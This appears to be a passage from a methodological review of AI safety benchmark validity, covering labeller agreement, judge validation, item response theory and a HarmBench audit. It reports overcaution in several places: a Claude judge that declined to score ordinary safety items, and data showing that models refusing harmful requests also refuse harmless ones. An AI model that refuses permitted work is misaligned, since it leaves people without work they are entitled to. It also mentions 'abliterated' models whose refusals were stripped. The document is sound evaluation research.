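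This approach suits claims about models in general, such as that polite wording lowers refusal rates. It can't help with a claim about a model that people already use, and it missed about a quarter of the false findings. *Reproducibility* (2025) also notes that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful and that AI venues don't require it, though researchers recommend it overall.

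Registering a plan does not prevent mistakes either. Gringras registered the wrong sycophancy items, and a configuration error gave the scaffolds half the planned output limit. But the paper lists nine departures from the plan, four of which have since been resolved, and readers can check the list against the registered document.

**Reporting everything tried.** *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests that reviewers ask how many configurations the authors tested and whether they shared the prompts and models in advance. For a small suite, listing every model and scorer tried takes little work. If the authors keep the models' answers, they can also easily run a second scorer on them.

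**Replication by another team** can test all of the authors' choices at once, but only if the new team makes its own. Running the same code on the same prompts reproduces the bias along with the result. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that Gringras tested, also wrote most of the study's software, and Gringras asks for a replication with software that a different model has helped to build. Such a replication can cost as much as the original study. But *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that better methods are no substitute for independent evaluators if a study's authors have a financial interest in its result.

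### The case for expert judgement

Removing the authors' influence altogether would also remove much of what makes a small suite useful. Lin and colleagues found an important weakness because they looked for questions that people often get wrong. A random sample of questions to chatbots would probably have contained few of them. Similarly, someone who has investigated invoice fraud will know which requests criminals need help with, and a large set of generic prompts may miss those requests.

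This is a good argument for letting experts choose the topics and define the harm, as long as they explain their choices, but a much weaker one for letting them adjust the threshold after seeing the scores or choose which models to report.

Experts can also test their own judgement. To check whether models got their questions wrong because of odd phrasing instead of misconceptions, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make an ordinary one of the same form. For example, they changed a question about where fortune cookies originated to ask about chocolate chip cookies. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these controls, so phrasing alone is unlikely to explain why they did worse on the originals.

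## Independent re-annotation and agreement between labellers

Authors can't easily see the assumptions they share, so other people have to check their labels. In independent re-annotation, people who did not build the suite label its items or answers again without seeing the original labels. If the new labels lead to a different score, the original score depended partly on who did the labelling.

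### Three things to label again

Outsiders can check whether a prompt is harmful, whether an answer is unsafe, and whether the model judge's verdict is right.

Labels on prompts determine which requests a model should refuse. Suppose a model refuses all 100 published prompts in the invented fraud suite, and independent labellers judge 10 of them harmless, such as a request for an ordinary donation letter. The model still refused 100% of the 90 harmful prompts, but it also wrongly refused 10 harmless ones.

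People may find it harder to agree on labels for answers, which determine the unsafe rate, than on labels for prompts. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, people checked whether items broke a stated rule. They agreed with the dataset's labels on 88.1% of the basic prompts but only 72.6% of the answers. The test's makers deliberately wrote answers close to the line between safe and unsafe, which probably explains part of the difference.

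A tester can better check the judge's verdicts by having people label the answers without seeing the verdicts, then comparing the two. People who are shown a verdict and asked whether it is right may simply go along with it. The tester can also use the same labels to check the unsafe rate.

### The procedure

The fraud suite's authors could proceed as follows:

1. Write the question and rubric for the labellers, and choose a rule for settling disputes.
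2. Draw a random sample, then add extra cases whose labels are most likely to be wrong, such as borderline prompts or answers that the judge marked unsafe. Record how many items of each kind there were to choose from.
3. Recruit at least three people outside the team, including someone who knows the subject, such as a bank's fraud investigator.
4. Remove the original labels, the judge's verdicts and the models' names, then shuffle the items.
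5. Have everyone practise on items outside the sample and then label the sample separately.
6. Measure agreement before anyone discusses the labels.
7. Settle disputes under the rule from step 1, but keep each person's original labels.
8. Recompute the headline result with its uncertainty, and publish it next to the original.

The extra cases from step 2 will distort the result if they count the same as the others. Say the judge marks 10 of a model's 100 answers unsafe. The labellers read all 10 of these and a random 30 of the other 90, and find 7 unsafe answers in the first group and 1 in the second. That is 20% of the answers they read, but each of the 30 random answers stands for three, so the estimate for the suite is:

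7 + 90 × (1/30) = 10 unsafe answers out of 100

The judge's unsafe rate of 10% matches this estimate, although the judge was wrong about at least four answers. The estimate is uncertain because nobody read the other 60 answers. The 95% interval runs from 8 to 20 unsafe answers.

Some teams save work by rechecking only the items on which people and models disagree. For *CRADLE Bench* (2025), which tests whether models notice signs of a mental health crisis, a psychologist reviewed the 131 of 600 test items whose human labels differed from two models' outputs. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers relabelled 84 answers on which an automated scorer disagreed with the first human label. Without seeing either verdict, they changed 18 of the human labels, which reduced the scorer's apparent errors from 84 to 66.

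This is an efficient way to find mistakes in human labels, but it can only make the scorer look better. The scorer and the first labeller may also have made the same mistakes, and nobody reread the answers they agreed on. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which used models to choose labels for human review in a task unrelated to safety, suggests adding a random sample of unflagged items to estimate how many errors remain. The 30 random answers in the fraud example serve this purpose.

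### Calculating kappa

The formula for kappa, which corrects the agreement between two labellers for chance, is:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, the share of items that both labellers label the same way. The chance agreement, pₑ, is the share expected if each labeller used "unsafe" equally often but assigned it at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative if they agree less often than chance.

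Suppose two people label 100 answers to the fraud prompts:

| | Second labeller: unsafe | Second labeller: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller: unsafe | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| First labeller: safe | 3 | 88 | 91 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. They agree on 5 + 88 = 93 answers, so pₒ = 0.93.
2. By chance, both would say "unsafe" for 0.09 × 0.08 of the answers and "safe" for 0.91 × 0.92, so pₑ ≈ 0.844.
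3. Kappa is (0.93 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844) ≈ 0.55.

Kappa is much lower than the raw agreement because unsafe answers are rare. Both labellers call more than 90% of the answers safe, so they would agree on about 84% by chance. If they had agreed on 45 unsafe and 48 safe answers, with the same seven disagreements, kappa would be 0.86.

A low kappa therefore partly reflects the mix of answers, but it also points to a problem that raw agreement hides. Of the 12 answers that at least one labeller called unsafe, the two labellers agreed on only 5. Their unsafe rates are almost equal, at 9% and 8%, even though they often marked different answers. Kappa is also imprecise in a sample of this size, with a 95% interval of about 0.25 to 0.85. Publishing the four counts in the table is best because readers can then calculate whatever measure they prefer.

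The opposite imbalance, with few safe answers, causes the same problem. *MHSafeEval* (2026) tests models acting as mental health counsellors. Its model judge agreed with one expert on 86.8% of cases, but kappa was only 0.327. The published figures imply that the expert called just 9 of 91 cases harmless, and that the judge agreed on 4 of those 9. *MHSafeEval* calls this strong alignment. The results show that the judge can recognise harmful answers, but provide little evidence that it can recognise harmless ones.

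An overall kappa can also hide low agreement on a single criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared how three model judges and people assessed answers to users showing signs of psychosis. The judges' overall kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but one judge had a kappa of only 0.34 on one of the seven criteria.

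### Relabelling WildGuardMix

WildGuardMix is a public collection of prompts for training and testing guard models. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six university students relabel some of its hardest prompts. To find these, they trained three small classifiers on part of the collection and selected prompts from the rest to which the classifiers gave, on average, a 35% to 65% probability of being harmful. The students first practised on 30 prompts, then labelled the selected ones without seeing the original labels or one another's.

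The students' labels differed from the original ones for 27.5% of the prompts: 15.2% went from safe to harmful, and 12.3% from harmful to safe. These changes mostly cancel out, so the share of prompts labelled harmful rose by only 3 percentage points. But a guard model that matched every original label would match only 72.5% of the new ones.

Much of the 27.5% could be ordinary disagreement over hard cases rather than errors in the original labels. On the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, their kappa was 0.55. If they called about half of these prompts harmful, two students disagreed on roughly 22% of them. Ferrao and colleagues also trained the same model on each set of labels. Its F1 score on held-out data was 0.811 with the students' labels and 0.800 with the original ones, which is modest evidence that the new labels are better. The sample contained only borderline prompts,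 so the error rate in the whole collection could be much lower.

### Agreement depends on the labellers

Two studies of mental health safety found very different levels of agreement among experts. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examined VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, without knowing which chatbot they were rating. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two labellers.

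In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers on eight five-point scales without knowing which model had written each answer. They had practised together for 90 minutes, but their overall agreement (alpha) was only 0.15.

The rating forms may explain part of the difference. The VERA-MH form has 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts, whereas the psychiatrists rated broader qualities such as empathy. The labellers also differed, since all six VERA-MH clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind it, and received feedback on their consistency between batches, while Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks. The two studies can't show how much of the higher agreement came from a clearer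 form and how much from a shared background.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a model made its limits clear. One gave 92% of the answers a 2 on this scale and wanted the model to state that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The first gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the second gave a 4, so averaging their scores for those answers gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's judgement.

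Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that better measurement cannot remove. That seems only partly right. A rubric could include a separate item on whether the answer says it comes from an AI, and the psychiatrists would probably agree on that item. Someone would still have to decide whether an answer without that statement is inadequate.

High agreement among like-minded authors is therefore weak evidence that their labels are correct. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected from random labelling, but not for agreement that comes from shared assumptions. The fraud suite's three authors could reach a kappa of 1 just because they all consider vague tips harmless.

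### Validating a model judge

Agreement between human labellers is a useful standard for a model judge. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable patterns of interaction, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the human labellers and 0.76 between the humans. The validation used only 90 answers, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

For VERA-MH, the judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81, higher than the clinicians' 0.77 with one another. A majority view is usually more stable than one person's and so easier to agree with, which means the higher figure doesn't make the judge better than a clinician. When Bentley and colleagues treated the judge as one more rater, the alpha for the whole group was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone.

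Replacing the clinicians with the judge would also have changed the overall result little. The most serious rating, high potential for harm, made up 21.8% of the judge's ratings and 23.9% of the clinicians'. But the four models the team tried as judges missed 15% to 23% of the cases that a majority of the clinicians put in this category. A judge can therefore produce a reasonable average and still be unsafe for finding individual dangerous answers.

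The labellers' instructions limit what a validation can show. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, 18 people labelled 3,000 answers under guidelines that closely matched the judge's own instructions, and the average kappa was 0.64. The VERA-MH clinicians also used the judge's rubric. Such comparisons show whether a judge applies a rubric as people do, but not whether the rubric correctly separates harmful answers from harmless ones. To check that, some labellers should first say whether they consider an answer harmful by their own standards.

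#### Correcting the unsafe rate

Human labels can also correct the rate on answers that nobody has read. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that dates from 1978. For an unsafe rate, it is:

corrected rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the judge marks unsafe, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it marks safe. Suppose people label 100 separate answers and find 20 unsafe and 80 safe. The judge is right about 16 of the unsafe ones (80%) and 76 of the safe ones (95%). If it then marks 10% of the answers to the fraud prompts unsafe, the corrected rate is:

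(0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 6.7%

The 95% interval that Lee and colleagues propose, which accounts for random variation in both samples, runs from 0% to about 19%. If we assumed the judge was perfect, the interval would run from about 6% to 17%. The corrected interval includes zero because a judge with a 5% false alarm rate would mark about five of 100 safe answers as unsafe. When unsafe answers are rare, most of the uncertainty about the judge comes from its false alarm rate, so the authors would learn most from labelling more safe answers.

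The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both samples. This assumption can fail if one model refuses plainly and another gives long, hedged answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against using error rates from one model's answers to correct another's. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so any mistake in those rates has a larger effect when the judge is weak.

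In Fiedler's test on biology questions, this divisor was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's, with the same judge. One comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. The VERA-MH judge's agreement with the clinicians also varied by model, at 0.92 on GPT-4o's conversations and 0.71 on Gemini 3's.

To compare two models on the fraud prompts, the authors should have people label answers from both and publish the judge's error rates for each model. If the correction's divisor is small, Fiedler advises treating all the estimates with more caution instead of just switching to another correction. Adding a second model judge doesn't solve the problem, because both judges may make the same mistakes.

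### A judge that declined to score

A judge can also fail by returning no score. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, tested a small Brazilian Portuguese model partly with MT-Bench-PT, a general chat test that includes six safety items. The judge, Anthropic's Claude, declined to score two of the safety items, whatever the tested model answered.

Claude's interface returns such a refusal as a normal response instead of an error. The team's software averaged the other four scores, and the report didn't indicate that two were missing. Menezes and colleagues found the same problem in all eight of their previous MT-Bench-PT reports. Their reports now give the number of scored items next to each average and list the judge's refusals.

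The missing items affected every model equally, which limits the distortion in comparisons between models. But a judge is most likely to decline to score the most sensitive items, so the average may cover only the milder ones. If the fraud suite's judge declined to score 10 of 100 answers and marked 4 of the other 90 unsafe, the software would report 4.4%. With all 100 scored, the number of unsafe verdicts could have been anywhere from 4 to 14. A person could read the 10 unscored answers in a few minutes.

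The main safety result from Menezes and colleagues doesn't depend on this judge. They used 218 harmful prompts and a rule that looks for the wording of refusals, and the rule counted 212 of the answers as refusals. After reading the other six by hand, they reported four refusals in unexpected wording and one real failure, which leaves one of the six unexplained. They put the true rate of harmful answers at 1 in 218, or 0.5%, instead of the 2.8% given by counting all six as failures.

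This check could only improve the model's result, because it covered only the answers scored as failures. Some of the 212 accepted refusals might open with an apology and then help anyway, so the team should also have read a random sample of those. Even if one failure is the right count, the 95% interval for the failure rate extends to about 2.6%. The paper keeps the uncorrected rates in its comparison with four other models, which is fairer than correcting only its own.

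### Defect or difference of opinion

Developers of safety benchmarks disagree about what low agreement means. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Two saw low agreement as a defect to remove. One, who works on evaluation methods in industry, called reliability "a necessary but not sufficient condition for validity". The other, an academic who builds mental health benchmarks, held group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring experts closer to agreement.

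A third developer, who works on pluralism in industry, saw disagreement as a sign that people really differ about harm. She gave the example of stereotypes, which vary by region, and thought a benchmark should capture the full range of views instead of enforcing one. The five developers came mainly from the researchers' network and social media, so the interviews show that both positions exist but not how common they are.

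If low agreement is a defect, the authors should clarify the rubric, retrain the labellers and report one final score. But they risk creating agreement instead of measuring it. Labellers may give in during discussion, and dropping disputed items raises kappa by removing the hardest cases. Li and colleagues note that safety benchmarks often exclude borderline items in this way. Authors who do so should report the agreement measured before any discussion and the number of items they dropped.

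If low agreement reflects real differences in judgement between labellers, the authors should publish each person's labels and show how the score changes with the labelling standard. Readers then get a range of scores instead of one number, but a company could quote whichever end suits it. Careless labelling could also be mistaken for a real difference in judgement.

Having labellers repeat the task can help distinguish careless mistakes from different standards. People with a stable standard will mostly give the same labels again a few weeks later, as one coder did in the contamination audit despite agreeing poorly with the other. The direction of the disagreements is another clue, since careless mistakes should go in both directions. Among Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, the most lenient gave a higher score than the strictest in 52% of comparisons and a lower score in only 15%, which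 suggests different standards.

The fraud suite's developers could first fix any wording in the rubric that confused the labellers, then treat the remaining disagreement as part of the result. If three outside labellers still find 8, 12 and 20 unsafe answers out of 100, the developers should report all three rates and describe the kinds of answers the labellers disagreed about.

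## Whether the score measures one thing called safety

Even if no developer trained on the fraud prompts and outside labellers agreed with the judge about every answer, the unsafe rate could still be a poor measure of willingness to help with fraud. It would accurately summarize a model's answers to the 100 prompts, but a model could get a low rate because it declines to help criminals, declines anything that mentions money, or writes too badly to produce a usable forgery.

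Psychologists check what a test measures by comparing it with other tests. Convergent evidence is agreement between different tests of the same thing, and discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different things. If the fraud suite measures what it is named for, its ranking of models should be close to that of another team's fraud test, and less close to that of a privacy or arithmetic test. Most of the studies below measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's, runs from −1 to 1.

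Makers of benchmarks often don't compare them with others that measure similar things. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 35.2% of the papers made this comparison, while 53.4% gave some evidence of validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of these benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning, and 8.1% are about alignment, so the figures describe benchmarks in general rather than safety suites.

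### Agreement on fraud, disagreement on privacy

The five suites that Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied all take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies, so they ought to agree about which models are safe. The researchers ran them on 13 open models: four ordinary chat models, six fine-tuned versions and three "abliterated" ones, whose refusals someone had removed. For each category of harm, they compared the average correlation between suites with the average correlation between that category and the others in the same suite:

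| Category | Same harm, different suites | Different harms, same suite |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

A clearly higher number in the middle column would be good evidence for a category. Four of the ten categories had a higher number there, but none by more than 0.03. Differences this small mean little with 13 models, since the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.84 would run from about 0.54 to 0.95. The abliterated models probably also raise the correlations, because a model that doesn't refuse requests will rank as unsafe on almost any test.

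This table gives the fraud suite some support, since another team's fraud test would probably rank models in a similar order. But a malware test probably would too, which suggests that fraud and malware tests both mostly measure a general tendency to refuse. That is fine for a claim about refusing concrete harmful requests, but it is a problem for a bank that wants to know which model is unusually bad at spotting fraud.

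Two privacy scores, by contrast, can rank the same models in almost unrelated orders. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts that scorers disagreed about most and found many borderline requests, such as a question about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise only step-by-step help. The suites' privacy prompts may also differ in content, because the researchers matched categories by label.

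Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, and dropped eight that gave unreliable rankings. Tests of the same ability, such as reasoning, ranked models consistently. But tests of refusal, bias and unsafe-text detection often had correlations near or below zero with other tests in their own group. The overall findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

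Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety tests are badly made, since a word like "bias" may cover several largely unrelated things. Either way, a good score on one bias test is weak evidence that a model will score well on another.

### How much of the ranking comes from the scorer

Tests can also agree merely because they share a scorer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell combined each of their five prompt sets with each of their five scorers. A model's unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 0.155 when they changed only the scorer and 0.099 when they changed only the prompt set. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05), and they call the comparison suggestive rather than conclusive.

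The strict JailbreakBench scorer gave steadier results across prompt sets than StrongREJECT's scorer, with an average standard deviation of 0.056 compared with 0.142. As with keyword rules, a scorer that gives steady results can still be wrong.

How much scorers disagree also depends on the prompts. They disagreed most about answers to prompts from HarmEval (0.197), which chose its prompts with a classifier that detects toxic language. They disagreed least about answers to prompts from StrongREJECT (0.107) and JailbreakBench (0.108), which selected requests with a specific, recognisable answer. The fraud suite could likewise ask for a finished invoice or letter instead of general advice.

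Changing the prompts and scorer had little effect on the top and bottom of the ranking. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. But WiroAI-Finance, a model fine-tuned for finance, moved across nine positions. Buyers rarely need a benchmark to reject a model that refuses nothing, and the rankings were least stable for the models in the middle, which are harder to choose between.

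Desai and colleagues found a similar effect with reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests. They used a regression to predict how strongly two tests correlate from whether the tests share a subject and whether they share a format (multiple choice, exact matching or a model judge). Sharing a format raised the predicted correlation by 0.275, and sharing a subject raised it by 0.138. One multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of other refusal tests.

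The scorer may also explain part of a result from the largest study of this kind. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could produce the observed correlations, on the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%:

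| Factor, as named in the study | Benchmarks | Scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity program and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Keyword rules |

The groups match the scoring methods at least as well as they match the subjects. AdvBench contains blunt harmful requests, as does much of HarmBench, yet it is grouped with a health benchmark that also uses a keyword rule. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries rather than validated constructs. Rescoring all eight sets of answers with one judge would help show whether the third factor reflects context or keywords.

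### Item response theory and saturated tests

Correlations between total scores cannot reveal whether a single suite mixes several things. For that, researchers look at each answer to each prompt, often with item response theory, which comes from educational testing. Its most common form gives the probability that a model passes an item as:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, which for a refusal suite means its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. A harmful request made to look innocent would have a high difficulty. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability.

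Suppose a request for a forged invoice has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. A model with an ability of 0 refuses it 12% of the time, and one with an ability of 2 refuses it 88% of the time. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the figures would be 38% and 62%, so the response would be much less useful for telling the two models apart. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, points out that two models that refuse the same number of prompts can therefore get different ability estimates.

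The same formula explains why easy suites stop being useful for ranking. The information that one answer provides about a model's ability is:

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

With a discrimination of 1, a prompt's item information is 0.25 if the model refuses it half the time and about 0.05 if the model refuses it 95% of the time. A saturated suite, in which nearly every model refuses the prompts, would therefore need about five times as many prompts to separate models as well as a suite whose prompts are refused half the time.

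Stewart and colleagues found that three of the four datasets on the HELM Safety leaderboard that plausibly measure refusal were saturated. Across 81 models, the average pass rates on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest were between 0.92 and 0.94, even though an answer passed only if both judges gave it full marks. The fourth dataset, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 0.67.

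A saturated suite still works as a minimum standard, since a model that fails it has a clear defect. But it contributes little to a ranking, so the other suites in an average determine the order. In the Future of Life Institute's figures, GPT-5 averaged 0.98 over HELM's five suites. Since no suite's score can exceed 1, it must have scored at least 0.87 on HarmBench, one of the five. Grok-4 averaged 0.84 and scored 0.40 on HarmBench. HarmBench therefore accounts for at least two-thirds of the gap between the two averages.

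### An audit of HarmBench

The obvious candidate for what HarmBench measures is a model's tendency to decline harmful requests, which Stewart and colleagues call "harmful refusal". If this tendency alone determined the results, one ability score per model should predict which of the 398 usable items it passes.

To test this, they hid a fifth of the answers, fitted several statistical models to the rest and used them to predict the hidden ones. They repeated this with five random splits and scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the statistical model gave to the actual outcome. A lower log-loss means better predictions.

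| Abilities per language model | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One (best version) | 0.322 |
| Two, with no assigned meaning | 0.287 |
| Three: standard, contextual and copyright | 0.258 |
| Seven: one per area of harm | 0.255 |

Standard items are direct harmful requests, contextual items place the request in a longer scenario, and copyright items ask for protected text. The version with these three abilities beat the best one-ability version in all five splits. It also did almost as well as the seven-ability version, with far fewer estimated quantities.

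The difference is real but not enormous. A log-loss of 0.322 means that the typical probability given to the true outcome was about 72%, and 0.258 means about 77%. Predicting the overall pass rate of 67% for every answer would produce a log-loss of about 0.63, or a typical probability of 53%. A single ability, together with the properties of the items, therefore accounts for most of the improvement over that baseline. HarmBench's score contains a good deal of information about a general tendency to pass, but it also reflects other things.

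Stewart and colleagues report a log-loss of 0.470 for another one-ability version, which uses the formula given above. This figure should not count as evidence against a single ability, because the fitting procedure probably missed the best values. A simpler version, which assumes that all items discriminate equally, reached 0.330. The paper's fit statistics imply that the simpler version also fitted the training answers much better, which should be impossible because it is a special case of the other. Under the equal-discrimination assumption, moving from one ability to three lowers the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263, so the main finding still holds.

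#### The copyright items

Copyright items are the clearest reason the score measures more than one thing. Estimated abilities on standard and contextual items correlated at 0.785, but ability on copyright items correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Whether a model prints a book's text depends mostly on whether it memorised the book, so a model that never did can pass without any tendency to refuse.

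The problem is smaller without the 100 copyright items. On the remaining items, a statistical model with one ability had a log-loss of 0.293, and one with separate abilities for standard and contextual items had a log-loss of 0.278. The two-ability model predicted better in every split, but the typical probability it gave to the actual result was only about 76%, compared with 75% for the one-ability model. Reporting the copyright items separately would therefore fix much of what is wrong with reading HarmBench as a refusal score.

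#### Models from different developers

Stewart and colleagues also looked for differential item functioning, which occurs when models from different groups have the same estimated ability but different chances of passing an item. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, using a cutoff strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely. Thirteen items showed a difference when they estimated one overall ability for each model, but only one did when they estimated ability separately for standard, contextual and copyright items.

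This suggests that part of the difference between the developers comes from adding unlike items together, but the drop from 13 to 1 overstates how large that part is. Under a looser cutoff, which about 20 of the 398 items would exceed by chance, the number of flagged items fell from 94 to 50. Stewart and colleagues also warn that the separate ability estimates are calculated from the same items being tested and can absorb real differences between developers.

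All these results come from HELM's version of HarmBench, and the original classifier and jailbreaks might produce a different structure. Many of the 81 models also come from the same few developers and share training methods, so they provide less evidence than 81 unrelated models would.

### Caution and ability as rival explanations

A refusal score can rise because a model has become more cautious about everything. In the data from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, which is strong evidence that they measure the same thing. Both correlated negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too.

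Desai and colleagues found the same opposition between refusal and over-refusal tests, although the boundaries between many other concepts were blurred. Researchers designed over-refusal tests to catch what refusal tests miss, and these results suggest that they do. For the fraud suite, harmless versions of the prompts, such as the fake invoice for a school play, would serve the same purpose.

Safety scores may also reflect general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared results on safety benchmarks with a general capability score and with the computing power used in training. Results on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with these measures. Progress on such a benchmark may come from making models more capable, without any work on safety.

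A safety test can be valid even if its scores are closely linked with ability, because a more capable model may really be more truthful. The problem is worse when a model can solve the test's items using a skill the test was not meant to measure. BBQ, the multiple-choice bias suite on the HELM leaderboard, includes questions such as who is strong, Maria or John, when the text says only that both go to the gym. The correct option is that the text does not say. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

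Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). They also found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result developers report in recent model releases. A developer could therefore report progress on bias when its model has mainly become better at reading.

Lower ability can also improve a model's safety score. A weak model, such as Llama 3.2 on SafeArena, can do less harm than a strong one that refuses more often, so the fraud suite should report the refusal rate next to the unsafe rate.

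### Must a useful score measure one thing?

A defender of safety averages could reply that nobody expects them to measure a single trait. Edwards and Bagozzi distinguish reflective measures, which are effects of an underlying trait, from formative measures, which together make up the thing being measured. Socioeconomic status is formative because researchers build it from components such as income and education. It can be useful even if those components are not correlated.

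The Apgar score adds up five signs of a newborn's condition, such as heart rate and breathing. Desai and colleagues note that such signs need not correlate. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) likewise describes convergent and discriminant validity as less helpful for formative measures. Weak correlations between tests of bias, privacy and refusal therefore don't prove that an average of the test scores is worthless.

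This is a good defence of an index called "overall safety", and Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can still rank models for some purposes. The defence does not justify a score named after one tendency, such as refusing fraud. In the review by Bean and colleagues, the concept being measured was defined as a composite in 61.2% of benchmarks and as a single whole in 36.5%, so both kinds of claim are common.

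Requiring a score to measure a single trait can make it worse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to reproduce full benchmark rankings of models using only 25 well-chosen items. For an ordinary average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the short ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with the full one. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing more raised the score on all three, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average is more coherent, but a model that refuses everything would get the highest score, so the ordinary average is closer to what most users want.

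A composite score still needs a reason for its weights. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward largely the same behaviour, so including both in an average counts that behaviour twice. An index of overall safety would also need evidence that it predicts something people care about, such as harm after release. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that safety researchers have barely begun to collect such evidence.

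It is also unclear how much a composite ranking depends on the suites in it. Gringras estimated a generalizability coefficient, which would be 1 if models kept the same relative positions under other benchmarks and scaffolds, and 0 if those positions did not carry over at all. The estimate was 0.251, but with only five models the 95% interval ran from 0.000 to 0.879. That interval is too wide to show that a composite is unreliable or to justify basing a release decision on one.

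For most purposes, it seems best to publish the components of a composite score and let readers combine them. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components separately. The fraud suite could report refusals of harmful requests and refusals of their harmless twins as two numbers, adding one line to a table.

### What a small team can run

Of these analyses, rescoring the stored answers with a different scorer takes the least work, and it can be done even with one model. With a dozen models, the fraud suite's developers could also check whether the models' ranking changes.

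Comparing rankings with another suite takes more models. These approximate 95% intervals show how uncertain a correlation of 0.84 would be:

| Models | Interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.16 to 0.99 |
| 13 | 0.54 to 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.69 to 0.92 |
| 53 | 0.74 to 0.90 |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat models from the same family as unrelated. Five models are too few to distinguish excellent agreement from none.

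The full study by Desai and colleagues took about 1,050 hours on H200 chips, more computing than many small teams have. But they released the models' results, so a team with a new suite needs to run only its own prompts. For the fraud suite, that means up to 5,300 answers from the 53 models, or fewer from a subset. The team could then see whether its suite ranks the models more like refusal tests, over-refusal tests or reasoning tests. Including tests with the same kind of scorer and tests with a different kind would help show how much of any agreement comes from the scorer.

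Item response theory is much harder to do well. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly distributed. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites their finding that 30 models are too few to recover item properties well.

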